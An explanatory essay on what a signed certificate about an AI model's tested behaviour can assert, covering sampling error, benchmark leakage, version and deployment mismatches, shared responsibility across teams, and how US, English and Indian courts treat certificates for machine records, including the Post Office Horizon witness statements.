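# Who can certify the tested behaviour of an AI model built by many teams

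## What a certificate about a model asserts, and who knows whether it is true

A certificate, or attestation, is a signed statement that something is true, which the signer issues so that other people can rely on it. The signer is the person or organisation that answers for the statement. Ship surveyors, auditors and engineers have long signed certificates, and AI developers now publish similar statements about how their models behave in tests. Nobody can personally inspect a large AI model the way a surveyor inspects a ship's hull, because one team gathers the training data, another trains the model, a third tests it and a fourth puts it into a product.

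Take an invented certificate:

> Assistant A, version 4.1, complied with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests (1.2%) in test T, and this is the version now on sale.

AI developers make claims of this kind in system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany a new model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 "maintained high harmless response rates" when users sent single harmful requests.

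Even if every team did its work honestly and well, the 1.2% is an estimate. The thousand requests are a sample of all the harmful requests people might make, and another thousand would have given a slightly different count. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n). With p = 0.012, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. If a competitor's model complied with 18 requests in a thousand, its measured rate would be 50% higher, but the difference would be too small to show that the model is worse.

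The formula also assumes that the requests are independent draws from the population that matters. If test T's thousand requests are rewordings of fifty originals, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. When the upper bound is near a limit, one more defect can change the decision. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an imaginary law firm that will tolerate defects in at most 3% of its memos. If one memo in a sample of 200 is defective, the upper bound is 2.35% and the firm may proceed, but a second defective memo raises the bound to 3.11%, which is over the limit.

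### Four facts and four teams

Whoever signs the certificate for Assistant A vouches for more than a count. The signer asserts four facts, and a different team knows each of them at first hand:

1. The items of test T were not in the training data (the data team).
2. The tested weights, the numbers that training produces and that fix how the model responds, are those of version 4.1 (the training team).
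3. The testers ran and scored the test as described (the evaluation team).
4. The product on sale behaves like the tested version (the deployment team).

The first fact matters because a model that met the thousand requests in training may have learned to refuse those requests and little else. Leaks of test items can be very large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a test question, and counted another item as leaked only if the model reproduced its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in one item. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks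 fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. Two of the others lost less than two points.

Only the data team can search the training data itself, and its search has limits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models, describes a search of all their training data for sequences of eight consecutive units of text that also occur in a benchmark. The paper notes that this will not catch paraphrased or translated items. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's team also searched for rewordings in the data for the later stages of training. The 20,671 samples it removed were only about 0.09% of that data, but they matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, spread over 22 of 30 benchmarks. A data team can therefore honestly certify only that it searched by a stated method and removed what it found. If Assistant A's developer started from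 another company's base model, its data team cannot certify even that for most of the text the model was trained on.

A developer usually has many versions of a model's weights at once, and their names are a poor guide to which is which. In April 2025 Meta entered its new Llama 4 model on LMArena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. Meta submitted a version it had customised to please human voters. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that, in LMArena's data, this version gave consistently longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025), and added the publicly released version to its ranking. People at Meta knew which version they had submitted, but the voters had no way to know.

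A company can also mislabel results by accident. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, according to the card's changelog. For the successors of those models, knowing the right weights would not be enough to tell which product a figure describes. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the two are the same model underneath, but Fable has classifiers (automatic filters) on top. So "model version" has to mean one exact set of weights together with its filters, its tools and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before the user's text. A cryptographic signature can tie a certificate to one file of weights, but an outsider who tests a model over the internet never sees the file. According to *API-TAIL* (2026),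 such a tester sees only the returned text, and honest providers choose their own settings and system prompts, usually without documenting them. Odd answers may therefore come from a substituted model or just from an unfamiliar setting.

The evaluation team knows how it ran the test, and its choices can change the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 handed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so testers had to decide whether to count the older model's answers as Fable 5's. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted them, producing a blended score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Neither firm made a mistake, but a reader who sees only a score cannot tell whether it includes the older model's answers. Test T would raise the same question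 if Assistant A passed dangerous requests to a more cautious model.

A good evaluation record, the stored log of inputs, outputs, scoring and settings, would let somebody else check a result, but such records are seldom published. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results on 5,816 models and sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to re-run the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers disclosed none of the basic settings and the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported anything. Among 181 groups of results from several organisations, 94 showed a gap above 5%, the paper's threshold for flagging disagreement.

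The fourth fact is the most likely to stop being true after the certificate is signed. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming product, to make the model's answers shorter. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. It removed the line on 20 April. The change did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model directly. An outside evaluator who tested the model through the API that week could have signed a statement that was accurate for the API but wrong for Claude Code.

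A deployment team can also fail to see what its own product is doing. In August 2025 a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour the share reached 16%. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company's evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported. Privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations that would have helped them. Deployment can also improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer website, made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. One remedy is to write the permitted variations into the claim. *CertClaim* (2026) proposes that auditors of programming services check whether some authorised configuration of the named model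 could explain everything observed, instead of comparing the service with a single reference copy.

Reynolds argues that it is not enough to collect four supporting certificates, in which each team signs a statement about its own work, because evidence for each link in a chain is not evidence for the whole chain. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. If the product also overlooks a controlling precedent in one request out of five, a fifth of the final memos are still defective, and neither study would reveal this because neither tested for omissions. For Assistant A, the data team might have searched for last year's edition of test T while the evaluators ran this year's. Or the training team might vouch for the full-precision weights while customers get a compressed copy.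 In either case, every supporting certificate could be true and the overall claim false. Somebody therefore has to compare the certificates, and Reynolds lists what must match wherever one connects to another: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period.

### A test done, a result, a safe model

Signers can use similar words to promise much more or much less. The most modest promise is that a procedure was carried out, such as "on 3 May we put the 1,000 requests of test T to version 4.1 and kept the record." An evaluation lead can know this directly, and it stays true even if the test was poor. A signer who certifies that the resulting figure of 1.2% is accurate must also vouch for the scoring and the identity of the weights, and account for sampling error. If readers are to take the figure as a measure of how the model treats harmful requests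 in general, the signer also needs to know that the test items had not leaked.

"Assistant A is safe" is a conclusion that test T cannot establish, however careful the testing. The rate would be 1.2% whether the twelve answers were rude limericks or usable recipes for a nerve agent. The amount of harm also depends on volume. If the rate carried over to a million harmful requests, the model would comply with 12,000 of them. Reynolds distinguishes a score that describes a test from a score that is used to make a decision, which also needs a defensible relation to consequences and to the people who bear them. Somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which is a choice about values.

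Conclusions can therefore change while a given test score stays the same. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". It says it became more uncertain after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, a reason it had already discussed in an August 2026 risk report. A more careless way to reach a conclusion is to infer it from how a product is built. Reynolds recounts that sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later study measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters.

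### The problem of many hands

When a certificate like Assistant A's turns out to be false, each team can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains that punishing individuals may mean punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome, while punishing only the organisation treats all its members as equally to blame or excuses them all, whatever each of them did.

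Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, and returned to it with co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). In 1996 she found many hands at four levels: companies produce software without any one person deciding everything, separate groups write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail in ways that look like faults in the code. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 involved the last two, since it was in the compiler that prepares programs for Google's chips. Machine learning adds more hands, because developers build on models that other people have trained. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm back through the stages as a solvable technical problem, and reject the view that the source is unknowable in principle.

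Thompson's remedy is to name the responsible person beforehand. An organisation appoints overseers, and if they neglect their task, everybody knows whom to blame, however many others contributed. A signature on a certificate likewise names someone to blame, on a small scale. But it can also be an empty gesture, and Thompson warns of people who "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences.

A reader of the certificate might want four things from its signer: enough knowledge to judge whether the claim is true; access to the data, weights, records and live product; independence, so that the signer does not gain from a flattering figure; and something to lose if the figure is false. All four are hard to find in one person. Thompson points out that knowledge and independence conflict, since much of what an overseer needs to know comes from years inside the organisation and from friends there.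 The head of Assistant A's evaluation team has knowledge and good access but works for the seller. An outside evaluator may be independent but sees only what the developer agrees to show. The chief executive can demand any company record and has a great deal to lose, but may not be able to tell a sound test from a bad one.

### What the signer stands to lose

The law has three main standards for deciding when a signer must pay or face punishment:

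- **Negligence** is failure to take reasonable care. The signer copies the 1.2% from a slide without asking which version the evaluators tested.
- **Strict liability** applies whether or not anyone took care. The signer made every sensible check, the figure was wrong anyway, and the signer compensates the buyer.
- **Knowing falsehood** requires that the signer knew the statement was false when making it. The signer has seen that the correct count was 60 in 1,000 and certifies 12.

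A person is ordinarily liable for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains. Strict liability removes the requirement of fault. Showing that someone knowingly certified something false requires the most proof, and most criminal penalties for false certificates apply only if the person knew the certificate was false.

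That last standard is much weaker when knowledge is divided among teams. If the data team knew that test items had leaked but the signer did not, nobody knowingly made a false statement. A negligence standard would cover some of these cases. On Thompson's account, ignorance does not excuse people who chose it or were careless, and executives can be responsible for an error they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Now that findings on leaked tests have been published, a signer who never asked the data team about leaks would have a weak excuse.

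Under strict liability, the signer pays for a false figure regardless of what anyone knew. This gives the signer a reason to demand access and hire people who can check the figure, but also a reason to promise less, by certifying only that the evaluators ran test T.

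## Certificates for machine records in United States courts

A signer who certifies only that the evaluators ran test T promises about as much as a laboratory technician who certifies a machine's printout. Federal courts in the United States routinely accept such certificates from technicians, and under the Federal Rules of Evidence the technician often does not have to appear at the trial. But the certificate proves little more than where the record came from, and in criminal cases the defendant's right to question witnesses further restricts its use.

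### Authenticating a machine's output

A party that offers something as evidence has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can meet that standard for a machine record by describing the process or system that made it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The drafters' examples were X-rays and computers. The burden stays with the party that offers the record, whereas English courts presume that a computer worked properly unless there is evidence that it did not.

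Machine output also usually falls outside the rule against hearsay, which excludes most out-of-court statements when a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of re-entering the country illegally said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed a Google Earth image with a digital tack, labelled with coordinates, on the American side. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that a tack placed and labelled by hand would have been a person's statement, and so hearsay. But the program had placed this one automatically, and the rule covers only statements made by people. The court treated the accuracy of the tack's location as a question of authentication.

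A witness usually had to come to court to describe the process that produced a record, even if the other side did not intend to dispute it. In 2000, a rule change allowed a written certificate instead for business records, and from 1 December 2017 two more rules extended this option to electronic records and copies.

| Rule | What the certificate establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 902(11), since 2000 | An organisation made the record at about the time of the event, from the information of someone who knew, as a regular practice | A bank's record of a customer's payments |
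| 902(13), since 2017 | An electronic process that gives accurate results generated the record | A computer's automatic log of the USB drives plugged into it |
| 902(14), since 2017 | Copied data match the original | A copy of a phone's memory with the same hash value as the original |

A hash value is a short code computed from the contents of a file. Two files with the same hash value are almost certainly identical.

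### Who may sign, and what the certificate must contain

All three rules call for a certificate from a "qualified person" (or, under Rule 902(11), the custodian of the records), but they do not define "qualified person". Courts had already worked out what the term meant for business records. In *United States v. Duncan* (1990), the Fifth Circuit held that the witness who introduces a record need not have written it or be able to vouch personally for its accuracy, but must understand how the organisation makes and keeps its records. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the Second Circuit accepted old web pages on the testimony of the Internet Archive's office manager, who explained how the archive captures pages and compared the prosecution's copies with its own. The drafters of Rule 902(13) imagined a forensic technician signing the certificate in their example of the USB log.

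The signer's job title therefore matters less than what the signer can explain. According to the drafters' note to Rule 902(13), the certificate must contain information that would be enough to authenticate the record if the signer gave it as testimony. A certificate that only asserts "our system is accurate" would probably fail, as the same statement would in testimony. The signer makes the declaration under penalty of perjury, so a lie can be a crime, though an honest mistake is not.

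Before the trial, the party offering the record must give the other side reasonable written notice and let it inspect the record and the certificate. The drafters recognised that a challenger may have to hire a technical expert, which affects how much notice is fair. But the minutes attached to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) record a federal defender's estimate that certificates for the records of Indian tribes typically arrive about a week before trial, which would leave little time to re-run an evaluation of an AI model.

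If the judge accepts the certificate, it establishes only that the record is authentic for the purposes of admission. The other side can still object that the record is irrelevant, contains hearsay or is wrong. In the drafters' example, certification shows that a spreadsheet came from the computer, but the other side can still argue that the figures are unreliable. If the judge admits the spreadsheet, the jury decides how much weight to give it.

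*United States v. Browne* (2016) shows how narrow a custodian's knowledge can be. Prosecutors offered Facebook chats with a certificate from a Facebook records custodian. The Third Circuit held that the certificate was not enough, because the case depended on who had written the messages, and Facebook does not verify that. The company could vouch for technical facts such as the accounts involved and the times of the messages. The chats were still admissible, but only because prosecutors had other evidence linking the defendant to the account.

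### When the analyst must come to court

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Since 2004 the Supreme Court has read this to bar "testimonial" statements by a witness who does not testify at trial, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine him. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if the speaker made it mainly to serve as evidence in a prosecution. The right does not apply in civil cases, so it would not affect a buyer's lawsuit against an AI developer.

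In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used three sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine. The certificates gave the result but not the tests the analysts had run. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the analysts had to testify. It distinguished them from a clerk who certifies a copy of an existing record, because the analysts had created a record solely to provide evidence against the defendant. That distinction protects ordinary certificates under Rule 902(11). According to the minutes in Furman, Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the rules committee, took the view that every federal appeals circuit has rejected confrontation challenges to certificates that only authenticate an existing record.

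The dissenters in *Melendez-Diaz* asked who the witness is when one person puts the sample into the machine, a second interprets the graph, a third calibrates the machine and a fourth certifies that everybody followed procedure. The majority answered in a footnote that prosecutors need not call everyone whose testimony might bear on the chain of custody or the accuracy of the device. Prosecutors can choose which links to prove, and gaps normally affect the weight of the evidence. But anyone whose testimony they use must give it live if the defendant objects. The majority added that routine maintenance records for the equipment may well not be testimonial.

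A laboratory cannot avoid the problem by sending a colleague of the analyst who signed the report. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had signed a blood-alcohol report was on unpaid leave, so prosecutors called another analyst, who knew the laboratory's procedures but had neither watched nor reviewed the test. The state's highest court had allowed this because, in its view, the first analyst had merely copied a number from a machine. The Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four. The first analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that he had followed the protocol and that nothing had happened to affect the result, and the defendant was entitled to question him about those statements.

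Justice Sotomayor, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that the case did not involve machine-generated results on their own. The Fourth Circuit had considered that situation in *United States v. Washington* (2007). Three technicians had tested a driver's blood with a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates and identifies chemicals. Instead of the technicians, the laboratory's director testified, explaining from the printouts that the blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP. The majority held that the raw data were the machine's output, not a person's statement, so there was no absent witness to confront. The dissenting judge thought the data should count as the technicians' statements. Under the majority's view, someone must still show that the machine worked and tested the right blood, and the director had to defend his interpretation in person.

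*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) narrowed how an expert can use an absent analyst's statements. The analyst who had tested suspected drugs had left the laboratory, and a colleague read her notes and report, then gave what he called his independent opinion. Arizona's courts had treated her statements as background to his opinion. The Supreme Court held that they were evidence in their own right, because they supported his opinion only if they were true. It sent the case back for a decision on whether they were testimonial. According to Furman, lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on a testimonial report without telling the jury what is in it, and most appear to say no.

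### Proposed Rule 707

These cases rest on the assumption that a human expert interprets the machine's output, but an AI system can do that too. A chromatograph prints a graph, whereas an AI program can print a conclusion, such as "these two faces match". If an expert witness relies on the program, the judge must check its reliability under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The expert must help the jury, have sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. According to Furman, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies if a party introduces the output through a Rule 902(13) certificate or a technician who only ran the program. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified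 the defendant as the culprit.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, voted on 10 June 2025 to publish the draft for comment, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported. The first of the draft's two sentences covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would be expert testimony if it came from a person. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. The second sentence exempted "simple scientific instruments".

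The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it might cover emails, and others found the exemption for simple instruments vague. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' hearing packet (2026) objected that readers would have to work out how wording meant for human experts applies to algorithms. Capra answered that a separate standard would subject the same AI output to different tests, depending on whether an expert presented it.

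Some critics feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free markets, argued that the rule's text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might look like permission to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That is, a judge who has no rule for such evidence may admit it without any test of reliability. Roth seems right about the present law, but the reply does not show that the published wording would have improved matters.

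The Department of Justice and a federal public defender disagreed about whether the problem had arisen yet. The Department said that it had not, and that judges could already demand an expert. The defender told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She accepted that a straight copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but thought the situation was different if an AI tool searched the copy for patterns or inferred relationships between people.

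The committee then redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and dropped the exemption for instruments. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice. The rule would exempt facts so well established that judges accept them without proof.

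On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee decided to study this version further before publishing it. Its report for the June meeting of its parent body, the Standing Committee, listed Rule 707 for information only, so the Standing Committee had no proposal to vote on. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

The promised conference took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. It opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft, Rule 901(c). *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy counsel did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI-made images. Rule 707 is still a draft, and public accounts do not make clear whether the committee decided anything about it that day. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes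 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

### An evaluation record for Assistant A

If a buyer sues the developer of Assistant A, the invented model from the previous section, over the claim that the model complied with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests, the buyer can use the developer's certificate against it. The hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when an opponent offers them. The developer needs the rules above if it wants to defend the figure with its evaluation record.

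The engineer who runs the test system looks like a qualified person for that record, even if a colleague started the test. She could certify under Rule 902(13) that the system sent the 1,000 requests of test T to a stated address on 3 May, with stated settings, and automatically saved each answer. To show that the process is accurate, she might describe how the system handles failed connections and report a trial run in which the saved answers matched the answers sent. Under Rule 902(14), she could add that the court's copy has the same hash value as the original log. If the system also computed a hash value for the weights it loaded, she could certify that value too. But she would need someone from the training team to say that those weights were version 4.1, and someone from the deployment team to say that customers get them.

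The log of answers records the behaviour in dispute, as the film of a crash test does, and the developer does not offer the answers as true. But if employees read the answers and marked twelve as harmful, the marks are human statements, and the developer needs an exception to the hearsay rule. The business records exception, with a certificate under Rule 902(11), might cover a routine evaluation, but probably not one that the developer commissioned for the lawsuit. *Washington* suggests that marks made by another AI model are not a person's statement, but they are still judgements about what counts as harmful, the kind of output that Rule 707 was meant to cover. The engineer can certify that the scoring model marked twelve answers as harmful, but her certificate does not show that it classified the answers correctly.

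The committee's draft note to Rule 707 lists questions a judge could usefully ask about such a scoring model: whether anybody has validated it in similar circumstances, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the other side has access. Few published evaluations would be easy to reproduce or audit, since most omit settings needed to rerun them.

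The claim that Assistant A complies with about 1% of harmful requests goes beyond the record. To support it, a witness has to explain why the thousand requests represent those that users make, how large the sampling error is and whether leaked test items could have lowered the rate. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on such specialised knowledge, so the developer would need an expert who satisfies Rule 702. The engineer could be that expert if she has the training or experience, but she would have to testify rather than only sign a certificate. The buyer's lawyer could then ask her what happened to the rate when the evaluators reworded the requests, or why they chose test T over a harder one.

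In a civil case the expert can draw on the work of all four teams, because Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably would. If the developer were prosecuted for a false certificate, it would be harder to present the evidence through one witness. If an outside evaluator had tested Assistant A for the prosecutors and written a report, under *Melendez-Diaz* someone who did the testing would have to testify, and after *Smith* another expert could not simply pass on the evaluator's findings. The developer's routine logs from before the investigation would be easier to admit, because they were not created for use in a prosecution.

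## Certificates for computer evidence in England and India

In the United States, a party may use a certificate under Rule 902(13) to authenticate a machine's record. English law once went further and kept a computer's record out of court unless somebody showed that the computer had worked properly. That requirement ended in 2000, while the Post Office was installing a faulty accounting system. Figures from that system later helped convict hundreds of the people who ran Post Office branches. India introduced a certificate similar to the English one, also in 2000, and now requires two people to sign it.

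### Section 69 and its repeal

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a statement in a computer-produced document to prove a fact only if it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any faults had not affected the document's accuracy.

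A schedule to the Act let a party prove this with a certificate from someone in a responsible position in relation to the operation of the computer. The signer could state things to the best of their knowledge and belief. They committed an offence only if they stated something they knew to be false or did not believe, so an honest signer could know very little without committing an offence.

The courts did not require much expertise either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a store detective testified that the shop's till rolls showed no sale of the goods found with the defendant. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this testimony satisfied section 69, because a witness familiar with the tills could say they were working even if the witness was not a computer expert. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), the clock in a breath-testing machine was more than an hour slow. The Lords admitted the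 reading anyway, since the clock had no effect on how the machine measured alcohol.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 served no useful purpose. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious or came from wrong data typed in, which the section did little to catch. Large networked systems were becoming too complicated for anyone to certify, and a person who received a printout from someone else's computer could not vouch for that computer. Oddly, the law also allowed an expert to base an opinion on a computer's output without satisfying section 69.

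Parliament repealed the section without replacing it. The courts returned to an old presumption that mechanical instruments were in working order, and applied it to computers. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), once a party shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that it worked. The Commission reasonably argued that complex systems are difficult to certify. Its belief that errors would usually be obvious turned out to be a mistake, because an error in accounting software can look exactly like theft.

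### The standard paragraph in the Horizon statements

Fujitsu ran Horizon, the Post Office system that recorded the transactions at each branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If a branch had less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster, who ran the branch under contract, responsible for the difference. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. In the High Court, Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) found that software faults could cause such shortfalls. The Post Office's own expert accepted that Horizon had had 11 bugs.

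For these prosecutions, Fujitsu supplied transaction data and a witness statement from the employee who had extracted it. A company policy of November 2002 contained a template for the statement. In paragraph Q, the signer declared that to the best of their knowledge and belief the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information it held. The paragraph ended with the sentence "I hold a responsible position in relation to the working of the computer." This wording is almost the same as that of section 69 and its schedule, which had been out of force for more than two years, so the law no longer required the certificate that Fujitsu's staff were signing.

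Andy Dunks, a security analyst at Fujitsu, signed such statements for years. The transcript of his evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *16 July 2024* (2024), records that he included the paragraph because it was in the template he had been told to use. He said he had believed that everything was working, partly because of checks the team made each time it extracted data, and he did not concede that he had signed the paragraph without knowing whether it was true. But he agreed that he had limited knowledge of how Horizon worked and of its bugs, and nobody had trained him to write witness statements.

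It was also unclear which computer the paragraph referred to. In 2019, when a lawyer asked Dunks in the High Court what "the system" meant in a similar paragraph, he replied, "I'm not sure what I was meaning by that". He later told the Inquiry in writing that he had meant only the software for extracting data, but at the hearing he first said that he had meant the terminals on the branch counters. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, had signed the same words. A lawyer for some of the subpostmasters told Dunks that Jenkins took "the computer" to be the one on which he was typing his statement. A jury would surely have thought it meant Horizon. A certificate about an AI model could be ambiguous in the same way if it referred to "the model" without specifying the version.

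Fraser found that Dunks "cannot have known whether those statements were true or not" and called the passage "meaningless assertion". There was no evidence that Dunks had taken any steps to check it. Dunks had also told the court that his team extracted the data and was not concerned with what was in it, which Fraser thought contradicted a statement verifying its accuracy. Fraser was more troubled that Dunks had denied there was a "Fujitsu party line" on the wording of such statements, since two colleagues had used the same passage in 2010. He found that Dunks had tried to mislead him. Dunks later told the Inquiry that he had taken "party line" to mean a story employees had been ordered to stick to, and had not thought of a template in that way.

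### Borrowed knowledge

Dunks also wrote statements about the calls that subpostmasters had made to Fujitsu's helpdesk. These used the stock phrase that the calls were all "of a routine nature", but did not contain paragraph Q. When he did not understand an entry in the call records, he asked the engineers in Fujitsu's Software Support Centre. He presented what they told him as his own knowledge, kept no record of the conversations and did not name the engineers. He said nobody had told him that he should.

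The Centre's manager did not want his engineers to appear in court after one of them, Anne Chambers, testified in a civil case. Dunks denied that he was covering for them. Whatever anyone intended, the man who signed relied on the engineers for his understanding of the faults, and they did not sign. If each engineer had signed a supporting certificate, the defence would at least have known whom to question.

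Dunks also assumed that calls the helpdesk referred to the Post Office's own support line were about business problems or user mistakes, and that if a call did not come back to Fujitsu, the support line had solved the problem. He had no access to that support line's records. In all his years of writing statements, he never reported that a call might have cast doubt on Horizon's data.

The case of Jerry Hosi, who ran a branch at Porters Avenue, shows what such a statement could leave out. In June 2008 a Post Office investigator asked Dunks for a new statement adding the opinion that the reported faults would have had "no effect on any counter discrepancy". Dunks sent a draft containing that opinion 54 minutes later. He said that they had discussed it beforehand, and that he would have done the work by then. One of the 33 calls concerned an error described in Fujitsu's internal log of known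 errors. According to the log, subpostmasters who went on balancing their accounts without restarting the terminal were "at risk of producing an incorrect balance". Dunks wrote only that a restart had fixed the problem. He told the Inquiry that the error was routine because the log included instructions for dealing with it.

Another Fujitsu engineer was more careful in the same case. In 2009 the Post Office asked Phil Budd to state that the branch's terminals were in "full working order" and would not cause a discrepancy. Budd declined because he had not run test transactions on them. He was willing to say that the terminals' files were correct and that the terminals should be expected to perform as required. A manager at Fujitsu told him that this was "all you can actually say". Hosi was still convicted in 2010 and sentenced to 21 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction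 in 2021. A careful signer can limit his own statement to what he knows, but he cannot stop a prosecutor from asking someone else for the rest.

### The engineer as expert witness

Jenkins, who had helped to design Horizon, knew far more about it than Dunks did. In 2010 he gave evidence for the prosecution at the trial of Seema Misra, who ran the branch at West Byfleet, and responded to criticisms made by the defence's computer expert. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal cleared her in 2021.

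In English law, an expert witness's duty to the court overrides any loyalty to whoever is paying, and the expert must disclose facts that could undermine their own opinion. Fujitsu's 2005 policy did not take account of how hard it might be for an employee to meet these duties. If the defence challenged Horizon's integrity, the policy allowed the expert to be "anyone within the Post Office Account", the part of Fujitsu that served the Post Office.

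In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had breached his duty by failing to mention bugs he knew about. Jenkins told the Inquiry in June 2024 that nobody had explained an expert's duties to him, and that he had understood his job as answering the particular questions he received. If that is right, much of the blame belongs to the lawyers who used him as an expert. In any case, relying on an engineer to reveal the faults of his own system was a poor arrangement when his employer had a contract to protect.

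### Would section 69 have helped?

Campaigners for the subpostmasters have good reasons to want section 69 back. Under the presumption, a defendant has to find some sign of a fault before the prosecution must prove that the computer worked, and the prosecutor or its supplier usually holds the records that might show one. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, argued in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, and that a lone defendant cannot look inside a corporation's "black box". If the prosecution had been required to show that Horizon worked, the defence could have asked to see the evidence for this, including the log of known errors, and a judge who was not satisfied could have excluded Horizon's figures.

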